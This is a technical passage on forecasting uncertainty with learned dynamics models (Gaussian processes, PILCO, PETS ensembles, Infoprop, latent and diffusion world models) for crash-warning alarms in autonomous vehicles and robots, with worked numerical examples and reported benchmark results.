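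The simplest way to forecast with it is to feed each mean prediction back in as if it were exact. In the scalar example with a = 1, this leaves the standard deviation at 0.1 m however far ahead the forecast reaches. After ten steps, a nominal 95% interval then covers 46% of outcomes if the errors are independent and only 16% if they persist. Girard, Rasmussen and colleagues, in *Gaussian Process Priors With Uncertain Inputs*, called this the naive method and replaced it with one that treats each predicted state as uncertain when it becomes the next input. They compute

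variance of the next output = average of σ²(x) + variance of μ(x),

where x ranges over the likely inputs. The first term is the model's typical uncertainty at those inputs. The second is large where the mean prediction changes steeply, so that a small uncertainty about the present state makes a large difference to the next.

In ten-step forecasts of a simulated chemical process, the naive method produced unrealistically small error bars. On a chaotic time series, the propagated error bars enclosed randomly sampled forecasts up to 100 steps ahead. Girard and colleagues took this as support for their approximation. But the check could not reveal persistent errors because, as Hewing and colleagues point out, the sampled forecasts were also generated as if the model's error were independent from step to step.

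Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, used propagation to train controllers. Their program, PILCO, learns a Gaussian process that predicts the change Δ from one state to the next, forecasts how a candidate controller would perform, and adjusts the controller to lower the expected cost. The covariance Σ of the state follows the recursion

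Σₜ₊₁ = Σₜ + Σ_Δ + cov(xₜ, Δ) + cov(Δ, xₜ).

In the scalar linear case, Δ is (a − 1)x plus noise, so the right-hand side becomes a²Σ + q, the same rule as before. The covariance terms account for whether states further from the mean also move further away.

When a Gaussian distribution passes through a curved function, the result is no longer Gaussian. PILCO uses moment matching, which replaces the result with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018) calls this the best unimodal (single-peaked) approximation by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. More exactly, it is the best Gaussian approximation by that measure.

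A faster method, linearisation, replaces the curve with its tangent at the mean, which can greatly understate the forecast's uncertainty. Suppose the next state is x², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The tangent at zero is flat, so linearisation predicts 0 with no variance from the input, whereas the true mean is 1 and the true variance is 2. In Deisenroth and colleagues' tests, linearisation was five to ten times faster than moment matching, but controllers trained with it learned to swing up a pole on a cart in about 83% of runs, compared with about 95% for moment matching. They attribute the gap largely to underestimated variances, which often do more harm over longer horizons.

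Learning failed in every run of the cart-and-pole task when the model's uncertainty was discarded altogether, compared with a success rate of 94.52% when it was included. This is good evidence that an approximate spread can help train a controller. It doesn't show that the spread is accurate enough to set an alarm, since a controller can learn to avoid uncertain states even if the predicted spread is too small.

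A single Gaussian is a particularly poor summary of rare failures. Suppose 95% of rollouts keep a car on its line and 5% slide 3 m to the side. The matching Gaussian has a mean of 0.15 m and a standard deviation of 0.65 m, so the chance of being more than 2.5 m off the line comes out at about 0.02% instead of 5%. A single Gaussian can also cause false alarms. If half the rollouts pass 1 m to the left of a post and half pass 1 m to the right, the matching Gaussian is centred on the post. Early in learning, PILCO's rollouts for a double pendulum split into groups like this, and PILCO then found a controller that brought them back together, which a monitor that only watches a vehicle cannot do.

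PILCO also treats model uncertainty as noise, which makes errors independent from step to step. In *The Past Does Matter*, Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022) call the independence assumption in earlier work on propagation incorrect. For a Gaussian process, the strength of the correlation between errors depends on the length scale, the distance over which the function's values resemble each other. If the length scale is long, neighbouring states share nearly the same error, which persists through much of a rollout. Errors are nearly independent from step to step when the length scale is very short.

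Hewing and colleagues tested three ways to include the correlations:

- Sampling the trajectory one step at a time and conditioning the Gaussian process on the steps already sampled is exact, but the computing time grows with the cube of the horizon.
- Drawing a whole approximate function at random and using it throughout a rollout takes time proportional to the horizon. Ten simple component functions were enough for their examples, though they expect complex applications to need hundreds or thousands.
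- Linearising the mean while keeping the covariances between steps takes time proportional to the square of the horizon. The results were almost perfect for an unknown constant offset but had significant errors when the unknown was a multiplying factor.

A 2025 review, *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, still lists the independence assumption as implicit in repeated one-step prediction, and notes that sampling whole trajectories becomes difficult over long horizons. Ensembles of neural networks offer a simple counterpart to drawing a whole function, since each rollout can use the same network from start to finish. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) included this option.

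### Predicting several steps in one go

Repeated prediction also makes the mean forecast drift away from reality. In *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics*, Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024) attribute this to one-step errors carrying through successive predictions and to the model having to work from its own predictions, which differ from the recorded states it was trained on. One remedy is to train a model that directly outputs the result of a whole sequence of actions, as Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) did in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*. But a direct model needs more training data as the horizon grows, as Girard and colleagues had already noted.

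*Learning with Imperfect Models* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analysed this trade-off, and *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory. Both papers consider linear systems and large amounts of data. The 2026 paper compares a one-step model rolled forward, a direct predictor with separate parameters for each horizon, and a compromise between the two, in which a one-step model is trained to minimise its errors over several steps.

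If the sensors show the full state, the rolled-out one-step model has the lowest error and the direct predictor the highest. For a scalar system with no control input, the 2026 paper's formulas give the extra squared error from imperfect fitting at the second step as 4a²s²/N for the rollout and (1 + 3a²)s²/N for the direct predictor, where a is the factor multiplying the state at each step, s² is the noise variance and N is the number of recorded steps. The coefficients of s²/N are 1 and 1.75 when a = 0.5, and 3.24 and 3.43 when a = 0.9. The rollout does better because it squares the one-step factor to get the two-step factor, while the direct predictor estimates the two-step factor separately from noisier data.

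The order reverses when the sensors show only part of the state and the model predicts from only the latest observation. A single camera frame, for instance, may show where a car is but not how fast it is moving sideways. In one of Somalwar and colleagues' examples, disturbances eventually fade by 10% a step, but in the fitted one-step model they fade by only 1%. More data of the same kind can't correct this, because the model lacks an input it needs. The direct predictor fits each horizon separately, so it doesn't compound this error from step to step.

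Somalwar and colleagues found the same two orderings in simulations of a nonlinear system, with 300 recorded steps and horizons of 5 to 25 steps. In a control test with hidden states and a 20-step plan, only the direct predictor led to a stable controller. Benechehab and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since training on errors several steps ahead helped most when observations were noisy.

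Road grip and other drivers' intentions are hidden from a car's camera, which favours direct prediction. However, these predictors have no memory, whereas a recurrent network can infer sideways speed from earlier frames. This restores part of the missing state and weakens the case against rollouts. The theory also concerns the squared error of point forecasts, so a direct predictor with a better mean could still have a badly calibrated spread.

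### The limit on early warning

A recurrent classifier trained on runs labelled as crashed or safe can serve as an alarm without predicting positions. It takes in the images so far and outputs the probability that the run will end in a crash. Probability theory limits how early any alarm, including this one, can warn.

Let F be a fixed event, for instance that the car crashes during the present run if nobody intervenes. Let Oₖ be everything observed up to step k. The best possible forecast is Mₖ = P(F | Oₖ), the true probability of failure given those observations. It is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value:

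E[Mₖ₊₁ | Oₖ] = E[P(F | Oₖ₊₁) | Oₖ] = P(F | Oₖ) = Mₖ.

The middle step averages the updated probability over everything the next observation might show. Suppose the present risk is 10% and the next frame has a 20% chance of revealing ice. If ice would raise the risk to 42% and a clear road would lower it to 2%, the average is 0.2 × 42% + 0.8 × 2% = 10%. If a forecaster could predict from the existing observations that the risk would rise on average, the present estimate should already be higher.

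This gives a simple test of a forecaster. Averaged over many recorded runs, its probabilities for the same event should not trend upwards or downwards as the event approaches. The test requires a fixed event. "A crash within the next two seconds" refers to a different period at each step, so its probability can rise predictably. A car heading for a wall three seconds away has almost no chance of hitting it within two seconds, but a second later a crash within two seconds is nearly certain. Some of the extra lead time from a longer horizon therefore comes from asking about a later period.

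The martingale also limits how many false alarms a given threshold can produce. If an alarm sounds when Mₖ reaches c, at least a share c of the runs with an alarm would end in failure. Since a share M₀ of all runs fail, the alarm sounds in at most M₀/c of runs. With a failure rate of 1% and a threshold of 50%, it sounds in at most 2% of runs, and in at most about 1% of safe runs. Lowering the threshold to 10% can bring earlier warnings but raises the limit on false alarms to about 9% of safe runs. There is no similar guarantee for lead time, because Mₖ can jump from 1% to nearly 100% just before the crash.

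A rollout is calculated from the observations, a trained model and random numbers, so it can't supply information that the observations lack. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no alarm that uses only Oₖ can catch more failures than a threshold on Mₖ at any given moment and false-alarm rate. With enough capacity and enough failures to learn from, a recurrent classifier would approach Mₖ, and a rollout could at best match it. PAPC's gains over DropoutVGG with lower-resolution images suggest that existing alarms may be far from this limit.

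Propagation can still be the better choice when failures are scarce. A hundred hours of driving recorded at ten steps a second contain 3.6 million transitions from which to learn a one-step model. If the car crashes once every ten hours, the same recording contains only ten crashes from which to train a classifier. With ten crashes, even an estimate of the overall crash rate has a standard error of about a third of its value, and a classifier must also learn how the risk varies between scenes. The advantage of propagation shrinks if the safe recordings contain few slides or near-misses, because the one-step model must then extrapolate in the states most relevant to predicting a crash.

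The other potential advantage is that a rollout can evaluate new plans. A classifier learns the failures of the controller that produced its training data, and its estimate may be wrong for a different controller. A model of the vehicle can predict what would happen if the car braked, swerved or held its speed. Chua and colleagues give a similar reason for learning such models, which do not depend on the goal and so can be reused for new tasks in the same environment. But a planner that searches many options may choose one that looks safe only because the model is wrong about it.

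### Hazards in view, out of sight and misread

Forecasting works best when the observations reveal the hazard and the vehicle's behaviour is well known. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s drifts towards the road edge at 0.4 m/s, and steering noise adds an independent sideways error of 0.05 m every tenth of a second. An alarm sounds when the predicted chance of being over the edge at the end of the forecast horizon reaches 10%. With a horizon of one step (0.1 s), it sounds when the car is 0.10 m from the edge, about 0.26 s before it would leave the road. With a horizon of two seconds, it sounds at 1.09 m, about 2.7 s before. In the earlier braking table, the warning needed at this speed is 2.1 s, so of these two horizons only the longer one gives enough warning.

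The image may look familiar throughout, so the steering network's own uncertainty may not rise. But dividing the distance to the edge by the sideways speed gives a similar warning without a learned forecast. A learned model should have to beat both that calculation and the one-step estimate.

Even here, uncertainty that persists from step to step can cause false alarms. For a car driving parallel to the edge at a distance of 1 m, independent noise of 0.05 m per step gives a chance of about four in a million of being over the edge after two seconds. If the 0.05 m is instead the same unknown drift at every step, the standard deviation after two seconds is 1 m and the chance is 16%, so the alarm would sound even though the car is driving straight. To avoid this, the monitor has to measure the drift from recent frames or use a shorter horizon.

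A hazard that is out of sight leaves far less room for improvement. Suppose one in a thousand hillcrests hides a stationary car, and the approach gives no clue which one. Until the car comes into view, the true probability of a crash is 0.1% at every crest. An alarm that warned before then would have to sound at all thousand crests, and 999 of the warnings would be false. A perfect generative model would put a stationary car beyond the crest in one rollout out of a thousand, so a hundred rollouts would include no stationary car about 90% of the time.

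Without indirect evidence such as brake lights, slowing down at every crest is the better response. If the driver or camera can see 30 m of road, the braking assumptions used earlier allow a speed of about 17 m/s.

The remaining difficulty is that a model can mistake a new hazard for something familiar, as in the earlier example of the unfamiliar tunnel. If a network treats a fallen tree trunk in plain view as a shadow, every rollout drives safely over it. Running more rollouts makes the estimate more precise but not more accurate, and extending the horizon doesn't help. The model's probabilities can even be perfectly consistent from step to step under its own predictions and still be far too low for the real road.

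Propagation can preserve doubt that exists at the start. Suppose an ensemble has five networks and each rollout uses the same network throughout. If one network classifies the trunk as solid, a fifth of the rollouts end in a crash, which is enough to trigger an alarm set at 10%. If all five mistake the trunk for a shadow, no rollout crashes and the alarm doesn't trigger. The monitor can't rely on the noise variance a network predicts to reveal the mistake, because Chua and colleagues warn that this variance takes arbitrary values on out-of-distribution inputs. An early warning of the trunk therefore depends on recognising that the current image is unfamiliar, which is a one-step problem.

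## How recurrent and generative models forecast uncertainty

A forecasting model for an alarm uses recent observations and planned commands to generate many possible futures, and a failure test checks each one for a crash. Some models predict vehicle states, while others predict compressed images or whole video clips. They also differ in where random numbers enter the calculation. Random numbers that represent noise should change at every step, but those that represent the model's lack of knowledge should usually stay fixed for a whole rollout, because model errors tend to persist across steps.

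### Recurrent networks with one dropout mask per sequence

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory, the hidden state h, from each step to the next. In its simplest form, with an input xₖ that combines the features of a camera frame with the current command, it computes

hₖ = φ(W(z_h ⊙ hₖ₋₁) + U(z_x ⊙ xₖ) + b).

W and U are weight matrices, b is a bias, and φ is an activation function. The random vectors z_h and z_x are the dropout masks, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. Another layer turns hₖ into an output, such as a mean and variance for the next state or the probability that the run will end in a crash.

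To forecast, the program draws one pair of masks and runs the network through the recorded frames to fill its memory. It then draws each next state using the network's predicted variance and feeds that state back in, until it reaches the horizon. For the next rollout, it draws new masks and starts again from the first recorded frame. Each pair of masks creates a slightly different network, which is used for the whole rollout. The masks therefore account for epistemic uncertainty, and the predicted variance accounts for aleatoric uncertainty.

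If the program drew new masks at every step instead, the masks' errors would largely cancel out and the forecast would look more certain than it should.

The spread also depends on the share of units that the masks disable. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as training data accumulate, but the spread may not if the designer fixes that share by hand. An ensemble does not require this setting.

### Ensembles with trajectory sampling

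Chua and colleagues' 2018 program, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), has five networks. Each takes a state and a command and outputs a mean and a variance for the change in state. Each network trains on its own random resample of the recorded transitions, with some repeated and others left out. Their predictions therefore agree where data are plentiful and tend to differ elsewhere.

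PETS uses its rollouts to choose commands, but the same procedure can estimate the probability of failure under an existing controller:

```
given: present state x0, controller, networks f[1..B],
       samples per network S, number of steps T, failure test

crashes = 0
for b = 1 to B:
    for s = 1 to S:
        x = x0
        for k = 1 to T:
            u = controller(x)
            mean, variance = f[b](x, u)
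            x = x + random draw from Normal(mean, variance)
            if failure test(x) is true:
                crashes = crashes + 1
                end this rollout
return crashes / (B * S)
```

The random draw represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the choice of network b represents epistemic uncertainty. In this version, each rollout uses one network from start to finish. Choosing b at random inside the innermost loop would instead redraw the network at each step. Chua and colleagues tested both versions.

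Using the same network throughout each rollout allows the two kinds of uncertainty to be separated. The average spread among rollouts from the same network gives the aleatoric part, and the spread between the networks' average rollouts gives the epistemic part. If five networks produce 20 rollouts each and 20 of the 100 crash, the uncertainty is aleatoric when each network produces four of the crashes and epistemic when one network produces all 20.

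This separation needs enough rollouts per network to average out their randomness. Chua and colleagues found 20 rollouts sufficient for control, but that is only four for each of five networks. The average of four random rollouts still has a quarter of the variance of a single rollout, and this noise inflates the epistemic estimate.

PETS learned four simulated tasks in fewer than 100 attempts each. On half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, it needed an eighth as much data as Soft Actor-Critic and 1/125 as much as Proximal Policy Optimization, two standard methods that learn without a predictive model. When Chua and colleagues compared versions of their program, ensembles of networks that also predict noise did best on every task except balancing a pole on a cart. The method of propagating uncertainty made little difference.

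That last result doesn't show whether an alarm should keep or redraw the network. PETS chooses commands by their average predicted reward, while an alarm depends on how often the rollouts contain rare crashes, and two methods can agree on the average but differ widely on rare outcomes. Chua and colleagues also found that PETS tolerates horizons that are too long, because the rollouts spread out so far that distant steps hardly affect the choice of command. In an alarm, however, such a spread would put some rollouts off the road in almost every situation.

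Because the predicted variance is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, they also keep it between the lowest and highest values found in training. The variance predicted for an unfamiliar state therefore can't exceed the training maximum, so the warning has to come from disagreement between the networks.

### How wide the forecast should be

A rollout that mixes noise with model error spreads more widely than the real vehicle would. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat this extra spread as a distortion and remove it with a method called Infoprop. At each step, Infoprop combines the ensemble's predictions into one mean μ and one noise variance σ². It also computes the epistemic variance δ², which is the average squared distance of the networks' means from μ. It then draws a sample ŝ as trajectory sampling would and estimates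 what the real system would have done, given that sample. For a state that is a single number, the estimate is a Gaussian with

mean μ + K(ŝ − μ) and variance (1 − K)σ², where K = σ²/(σ² + δ²).

If the networks agree, δ² is zero and K is one, so Infoprop uses the sample unchanged, but if they disagree strongly, K is close to zero and the sample has little influence. Since ŝ has variance σ² + δ², the total variance is K²(σ² + δ²) + (1 − K)σ², which simplifies to σ², so the rollout spreads only as much as the estimated noise.

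Infoprop also tracks how unreliable the rollout has become. The entropy of the Gaussian above measures how much information about the real system the program loses in one step, and the program adds up these losses. It ends a rollout when a single loss exceeds the 99th percentile of losses on the training data, or when the sum exceeds 100 times the 1st percentile.

Frauenknecht and colleagues tested Infoprop on a simulated one-legged hopping robot after 120,000 steps of experience. Over 20 steps, its rollouts matched the training data much better than trajectory sampling's did. With the stopping rule, they could run for up to 100 steps, compared with 10 or 11 for two earlier methods. However, learning was unstable on a simulated humanoid, and rollouts for a four-legged robot became shorter as training went on. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) also reports that trajectory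 sampling systematically overestimates randomness as model errors accumulate, while Infoprop stays close to the real system.

This finding is compatible with the theory that redrawing the model's error at each step makes forecasts too narrow, because the two judge width by different standards. Suppose that deviations neither grow nor shrink, that each step adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and that the networks' one-step predictions also differ with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. After 20 steps, noise alone gives a standard deviation of 0.45 m. Redrawing the network at each step gives 0.63 m, which overstates the noise. Keeping the same network throughout each rollout gives 2.05 m, so 0.63 m greatly understates what the forecaster doesn't know.

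Frauenknecht and colleagues have good reason to want only the noise when training a controller, but an alarm also needs the epistemic uncertainty. If one network in five predicts that the car will slide on an unfamiliar surface, Infoprop pulls that network's rollouts towards the average and may remove the crash from the forecast. The stopping rule may be more useful for a warning than the rollouts. If a car needs 2.1 s to stop and its rollouts become unreliable after 0.8 s, it is driving too fast for its model to forecast the whole stop reliably, even if no rollout shows a crash. Frauenknecht and colleagues did not test this use.

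### Predicting where the model will be unsure

To warn of an unfamiliar tunnel ahead, a forecaster has to estimate epistemic uncertainty at the states the vehicle will reach. *Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) computes such an estimate for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot.

The model reads the last 32 observations, which cover 0.64 s at 50 steps a second. Each observation contains 45 numbers, including speeds, joint positions and joint torques. A recurrent network summarises this history, and five small output networks each predict a mean and variance for the next observation. The program feeds the average of the five means back in as if it were a real observation. The variance between the five means is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty for that step.

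All five output networks continue from the same averaged prediction, so their disagreements don't accumulate into separate predicted trajectories. The estimate at step 20 therefore measures how much the networks disagree about the next observation if the robot reaches the predicted state, not how uncertain that state is. In plotted rollouts, the estimate closely followed the growing prediction error, while the predicted noise stayed low.

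Li and colleagues used the estimate as a penalty when training a walking controller entirely inside the model. With a penalty weight of 0.5 or less, the controller exploited errors in the model, scoring well in predicted runs but often colliding or failing to walk when tested. With a weight of 2 or more, it mostly stood still or made small movements. A weight of 1 worked. The estimate must therefore be high in at least some places where the model is wrong, but this doesn't show how often an alarm based on it would be right.

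Two features of the design could hide a hazard. First, the five output networks share one recurrent network, so if it encodes a new situation as a familiar one, all five receive the same misleading input and their predictions may agree. Second, the training data for one experiment contained no falls or collisions. Li and colleagues recorded about an hour of real walking, or 180,000 transitions. They consider the lack of failures an advantage for training, because the penalty keeps the controller close to the recorded behaviour. A monitor can't keep the robot close to that behaviour, and it would have to predict falls with a model trained without any examples of them. Li and colleagues also note that the ensemble does not eliminate compounding errors over long rollouts.

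### Training on errors several steps ahead

Li and colleagues trained their model on predictions up to eight steps ahead, all with equal weight. Benechehab and colleagues studied how to choose such weights. Their loss is

L = α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + … + α_h L_h,

where L_j is the squared error j steps ahead and the weights α_j sum to one. They set α_j proportional to β^j, so a β below one favours near predictions and a β above one favours distant ones. During training, the program follows the effect of each parameter through every repeated use of the model, which accounts for the way an early error alters later inputs.

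A scalar example shows why this helps with noisy sensors. Let the true state shrink from s to θs and then to θ²s, and let each observation have noise of variance σ². Fitting only the first observation, o₁, estimates θ as o₁/s, with variance σ²/s². Fitting only the second, o₂, estimates θ as √(o₂/s), with variance of about σ²/(4θ²s²) when the noise is small. For θ = 0.9 this is less than a third of the one-step variance, because taking the square root shrinks the effect of the noise. The two-step estimate becomes biased when the noise is large. In simulations, the estimate from an equal mix of both losses had lower variance than the one-step estimate and no significant bias.

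Benechehab and colleagues then trained neural networks on recordings of simulated robots and measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average. The scores below are averages over horizons of 1 to 100 steps for a pole on a randomly moving cart. Noise is given as a percentage of the state's range.

| Sensor noise | One-step loss | Ten-step loss |
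|---|---|---|
| None | 0.972 | 0.986 |
| 1% | 0.864 | 0.954 |
| 2% | 0.508 | 0.836 |

On recordings of a half-trained half-cheetah with 2% noise, however, the ten-step loss scored 0.702, worse than the one-step loss at 0.718. The best weights for the ten-step loss concentrated on the near future, with an average horizon of two to three steps. The benefit also mostly disappeared in control. Without noise, losses over two and four steps gave slightly better controllers than the one-step loss. With 1% noise, the only loss that helped was a ten-step loss with weights tuned for the control task, and the improvement was marginal.

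These models predict a single future without a spread. Benechehab and colleagues also trained a version that predicts a variance and draws random states during training, but its predictions were inaccurate at later horizons. They suspect it underestimated the variance and note that a sound estimate would require many rollouts from each starting point. The R² scores also apply only when the model receives the actual future commands. A monitor has to predict those commands, which adds another source of error.

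### Separating noise from model error over long trajectories

A model that learns noise from its own prediction errors can count epistemic uncertainty twice. If it has too little data to predict a turn, it will learn a large noise variance for that turn, and the ensemble members' predictions will also differ. In *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023) try to avoid this by training two models one after the other.

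The method first trains an ensemble of recurrent networks to predict whole trajectories from a starting state and a sequence of commands. For each training example, it picks one network at random and subtracts that network's forecast from the recorded trajectory. A conditional variational autoencoder then learns to generate such differences. This type of autoencoder uses a random code, and here it also receives the states and commands as input. To make a forecast, the program picks a network, computes its trajectory and adds a generated difference. The choice of network represents the epistemic uncertainty, and the random code represents the aleatoric uncertainty.

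The separation follows from splitting the total error. If y is the recorded trajectory, ŷ the chosen network's forecast and m the ensemble's average forecast, then

y − m = (ŷ − m) + (y − ŷ).

Acharya and colleagues call the first term on the right epistemic and the second aleatoric, but the second can also contain model error. If every network in the ensemble underestimates how far a vehicle slides, the difference between the record and the forecast includes that mistake, and the autoencoder learns it as noise. The forecast may then be accurate in situations like those in the training data, but the label "aleatoric" would be wrong.

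The method was tested in two simulators. In one, a jointed arm pushes a ball to a target while random noise disturbs its commands, and the forecasts cover 120 steps. In the other, a drone flies to a target with a payload whose mass the model can't observe, and the forecasts cover 60 steps. For each of 250 starting situations per test, the model predicted the probability of reaching the target in time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a lower score is better.

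| Task and training data | Two-part method | Single autoencoder | Gaussian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, full data | 0.072 | 0.391 | 0.416 |
| Arm, a tenth of the data | 0.061 | 0.439 | 0.539 |
| Drone, full data | 0.190 | 0.272 | 0.712 |
| Drone, reduced data | 0.245 | 0.327 | 0.782 |

The single autoencoder learns whole trajectories without separating the types of uncertainty. The Gaussian network predicts a mean and variance one step at a time, as each network in PETS does.

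A forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25. Both comparison models did worse on every test, so their long forecasts were misleading as probabilities. The two-part method was far better on the arm, but it barely beat the constant 50% forecast on the drone with reduced data. The payload may explain part of the difficulty, because its mass is unknown but stays the same throughout a flight, and a Gaussian network that draws new noise at every step can't represent an unknown that persists.

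### Latent world models

The models described so far predict a few dozen physical quantities. When a car encounters an unfamiliar object, its camera doesn't provide such quantities directly, and an image of 80 by 160 pixels with three colour channels contains 38,400 numbers. Latent world models compress each image into a short code and predict future codes.

An early design, which Ha and Schmidhuber used in 2018 to drive a simulated racing car, has two parts. A variational autoencoder turns each frame into a code z. A recurrent network then takes the present code, the command a and its hidden state h, and outputs a mixture of Gaussians for the next code:

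p(zₖ₊₁) = π₁N(μ₁, σ₁²) + π₂N(μ₂, σ₂²) + … ,

where the shares π add up to one. The program draws a code from this mixture, feeds it back and repeats. Unlike a single Gaussian, a mixture can represent both ways round a post.

The recurrent state-space model, which the planning program PlaNet introduced in 2019 and the Dreamer programs developed further, trains compression and prediction together. It divides the state into a deterministic part h and a random part z. Each step works as follows:

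1. The network updates the deterministic part from the previous state and command: hₖ = f(hₖ₋₁, zₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁).
2. If a new frame oₖ is available, the network draws zₖ from q(z | hₖ, oₖ), a distribution that takes the frame into account.
3. If the step lies in the future, the network draws zₖ from p(z | hₖ), which has to manage without a frame.
4. A decoder can turn hₖ and zₖ into an image, and other output layers can turn them into a reward or a crash probability.

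Training rewards accurate reconstructions and penalises the difference between q and p, so the network learns to predict the code it would have inferred from the next frame. The deterministic part carries information over many steps without added noise. The random part lets the model predict several futures from the same past, such as a pedestrian waiting or stepping out.

The random draws represent aleatoric uncertainty, together with anything else the training data left unpredictable. They do not capture epistemic uncertainty, since p can be narrow and wrong on an unfamiliar road. Designers can estimate epistemic uncertainty from the differences between the predictions of an ensemble of networks that share a code, as Li and colleagues do with their output networks. These predictions depend only on what the encoder preserves, so they cannot reflect an unfamiliar obstacle that it leaves out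 of the code.

### Diffusion and video models

A diffusion model can generate several seconds of future video, or a whole trajectory, without predicting one step at a time. For training, the program takes a recorded future x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

x_τ = √c_τ · x₀ + √(1 − c_τ) · ε,

where c_τ falls from nearly one to nearly zero as the noise level τ rises. The network receives the noisy future, the noise level, the past frames and the planned commands, and learns to predict ε. To generate a future, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. Another random start gives another future.

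This design naturally handles uncertainty about conditions that persist throughout a clip. If the past frames don't show whether a road is icy, the model can generate one clip in which the car slides throughout and another in which it grips throughout. Drawing independent errors at each step would instead mix icy and dry road within the same clip. Most video models cover only a few seconds at a time, so longer forecasts require chaining clips, and errors at the end of one clip carry over into the next.

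The differences between clips mainly reflect the variety in the training data, so all the clips can show the same outcome and still be wrong about an unfamiliar object. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, a designer can train several diffusion models and compare them, which takes several times the computation. A designer can also train an extra output on recorded errors to predict how far each part of the generated image will be from the real one. This confidence output takes little computation to run, but it lowers its confidence in an unfamiliar scene only if it detects that the scene is unfamiliar. It therefore needs testing on scenes unlike its training data.

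### Translating unfamiliar images into familiar ones

An unfamiliar image does not always mean danger. A robot trained in buildings with white ceilings can probably drive safely under a black one. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) presents a forecaster designed to ignore such changes but respond to new obstacles.

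A variational autoencoder, trained only on familiar images, encodes the camera image as a distribution over 32-number codes. The program draws several codes and decodes each into an image, which usually resembles the training data. A second network takes each decoded image and the next 16 steering commands and predicts a collision or no collision for each step. From 100 samples the program computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the predicted time to collision. It asks for help when

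μ − βσ < 2 seconds.

If the mean is 3 s and the standard deviation σ is 0.8 s, subtracting βσ from the mean gives 2.2 s when β is 1, so the robot keeps driving, and 1.4 s when β is 2, so it asks for help. The random codes represent uncertainty about the image, and an ensemble or dropout represents uncertainty about the collision network. σ stays small if the decoded images differ in ways that don't change the collision forecast, such as showing a black ceiling as white or grey, but grows if they show an unknown object as a chair in one image and empty floor in another, because the forecasts then differ.

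McAllister and colleagues tested this on recordings from a small radio-controlled car, using 53,018 short drives in one building for training and 29,138 in another for testing. They assumed that a request for help always prevents the crash. The table shows the percentage of crashes averted when the car drives itself for a given share of the time.

| Method | 50% autonomous | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
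| Ensemble | 89.6 | 81.7 | 65.2 |
| Ensemble with translation | 91.4 | 83.0 | 64.0 |
| Dropout | 82.0 | 74.9 | 56.8 |
| Dropout with translation | 88.9 | 79.1 | 56.6 |
| Unfamiliarity of the image alone | 23.6 | 13.3 | 7.6 |

Translation improved results when the car requested help often, but not at 90% autonomy, which is closer to practical use. Translation helped more in the simulator, where it improved results with unfamiliar traffic cones even when the car drove itself most of the time.

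The last row is worse than chance, because asking for help at random half the time would avert about half of the crashes. Nearly everything in a new building looks somewhat unfamiliar. A plain wall just ahead may even be easier to reconstruct than an open corridor, which would make the score lowest just before a crash. SelfOracle got good results with a similar score, but in tests where bad weather itself caused the failures.

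The method assumes that familiar and unfamiliar images vary in the same underlying ways, such as the position of walls and obstacles. McAllister and colleagues expect the encoder to filter out features that vary little in the training data, and the decoder to fill the gaps with familiar content. This makes the ceiling harmless, but it can also remove a hazard. If the training roads were always clear, the encoder may discard a fallen trunk and the decoder may put clean asphalt in its place. Every sample then shows an empty road, so σ stays small and the collision network receives nothing that would trigger a warning.

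An unfamiliar object should produce a wide range of codes, but training does not enforce this because the encoder never trains on unfamiliar images. McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder may be unreliable on such images and that the method has no guarantee. When they plotted the codes, most test images had values that also occurred in training, though often rarely. A separate check of the original image might catch a trunk that translation removes, but the unfamiliarity scores of training and test images overlapped considerably.

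### Computing cost

The cost of an ensemble forecast is roughly

networks × samples per network × steps.

With five networks, 20 samples per network and 20 steps of 0.1 s, one two-second forecast takes 2,000 network evaluations. Chua and colleagues consider control rates below 20 Hz undesirable for robots, which leaves at most 50 ms per cycle. If the computer ran the evaluations one after another, each would have to finish in 25 microseconds. But the 100 rollouts are independent, so a graphics processor can advance them together. The 20 steps must still run in sequence, which leaves 2.5 ms for each.

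This is feasible for small networks that predict physical states. A half-cheetah network in PETS, with three layers of 250 units, needs about 140,000 multiplications per evaluation, or 280 million for the whole forecast. A controller that works from images is a larger obstacle, because it must compute a new command at each predicted step. The drone controller described earlier took 38.9 ms per pass. Twenty passes in sequence take 0.78 s, even if the computer processes all 100 rollouts as quickly as one, and a car at 20 m/s travels almost 16 m in that time. A latent world model can reduce this time if the controller takes the short code directly as input.

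Searching for a safe command takes far more computation than monitoring the present controller. Chua and colleagues evaluated 2,500 candidate command sequences, in five rounds of 500, when they tested their search method on the simulator itself. With a learned model, 20 rollouts per candidate and 20 steps per rollout, such a search would take a million evaluations per cycle, 500 times as many as the monitor. The rounds must run one after another, as must the 20 steps within each, so the computer would have 0.5 ms for the 10,000 evaluations in each of the 100 successive steps.

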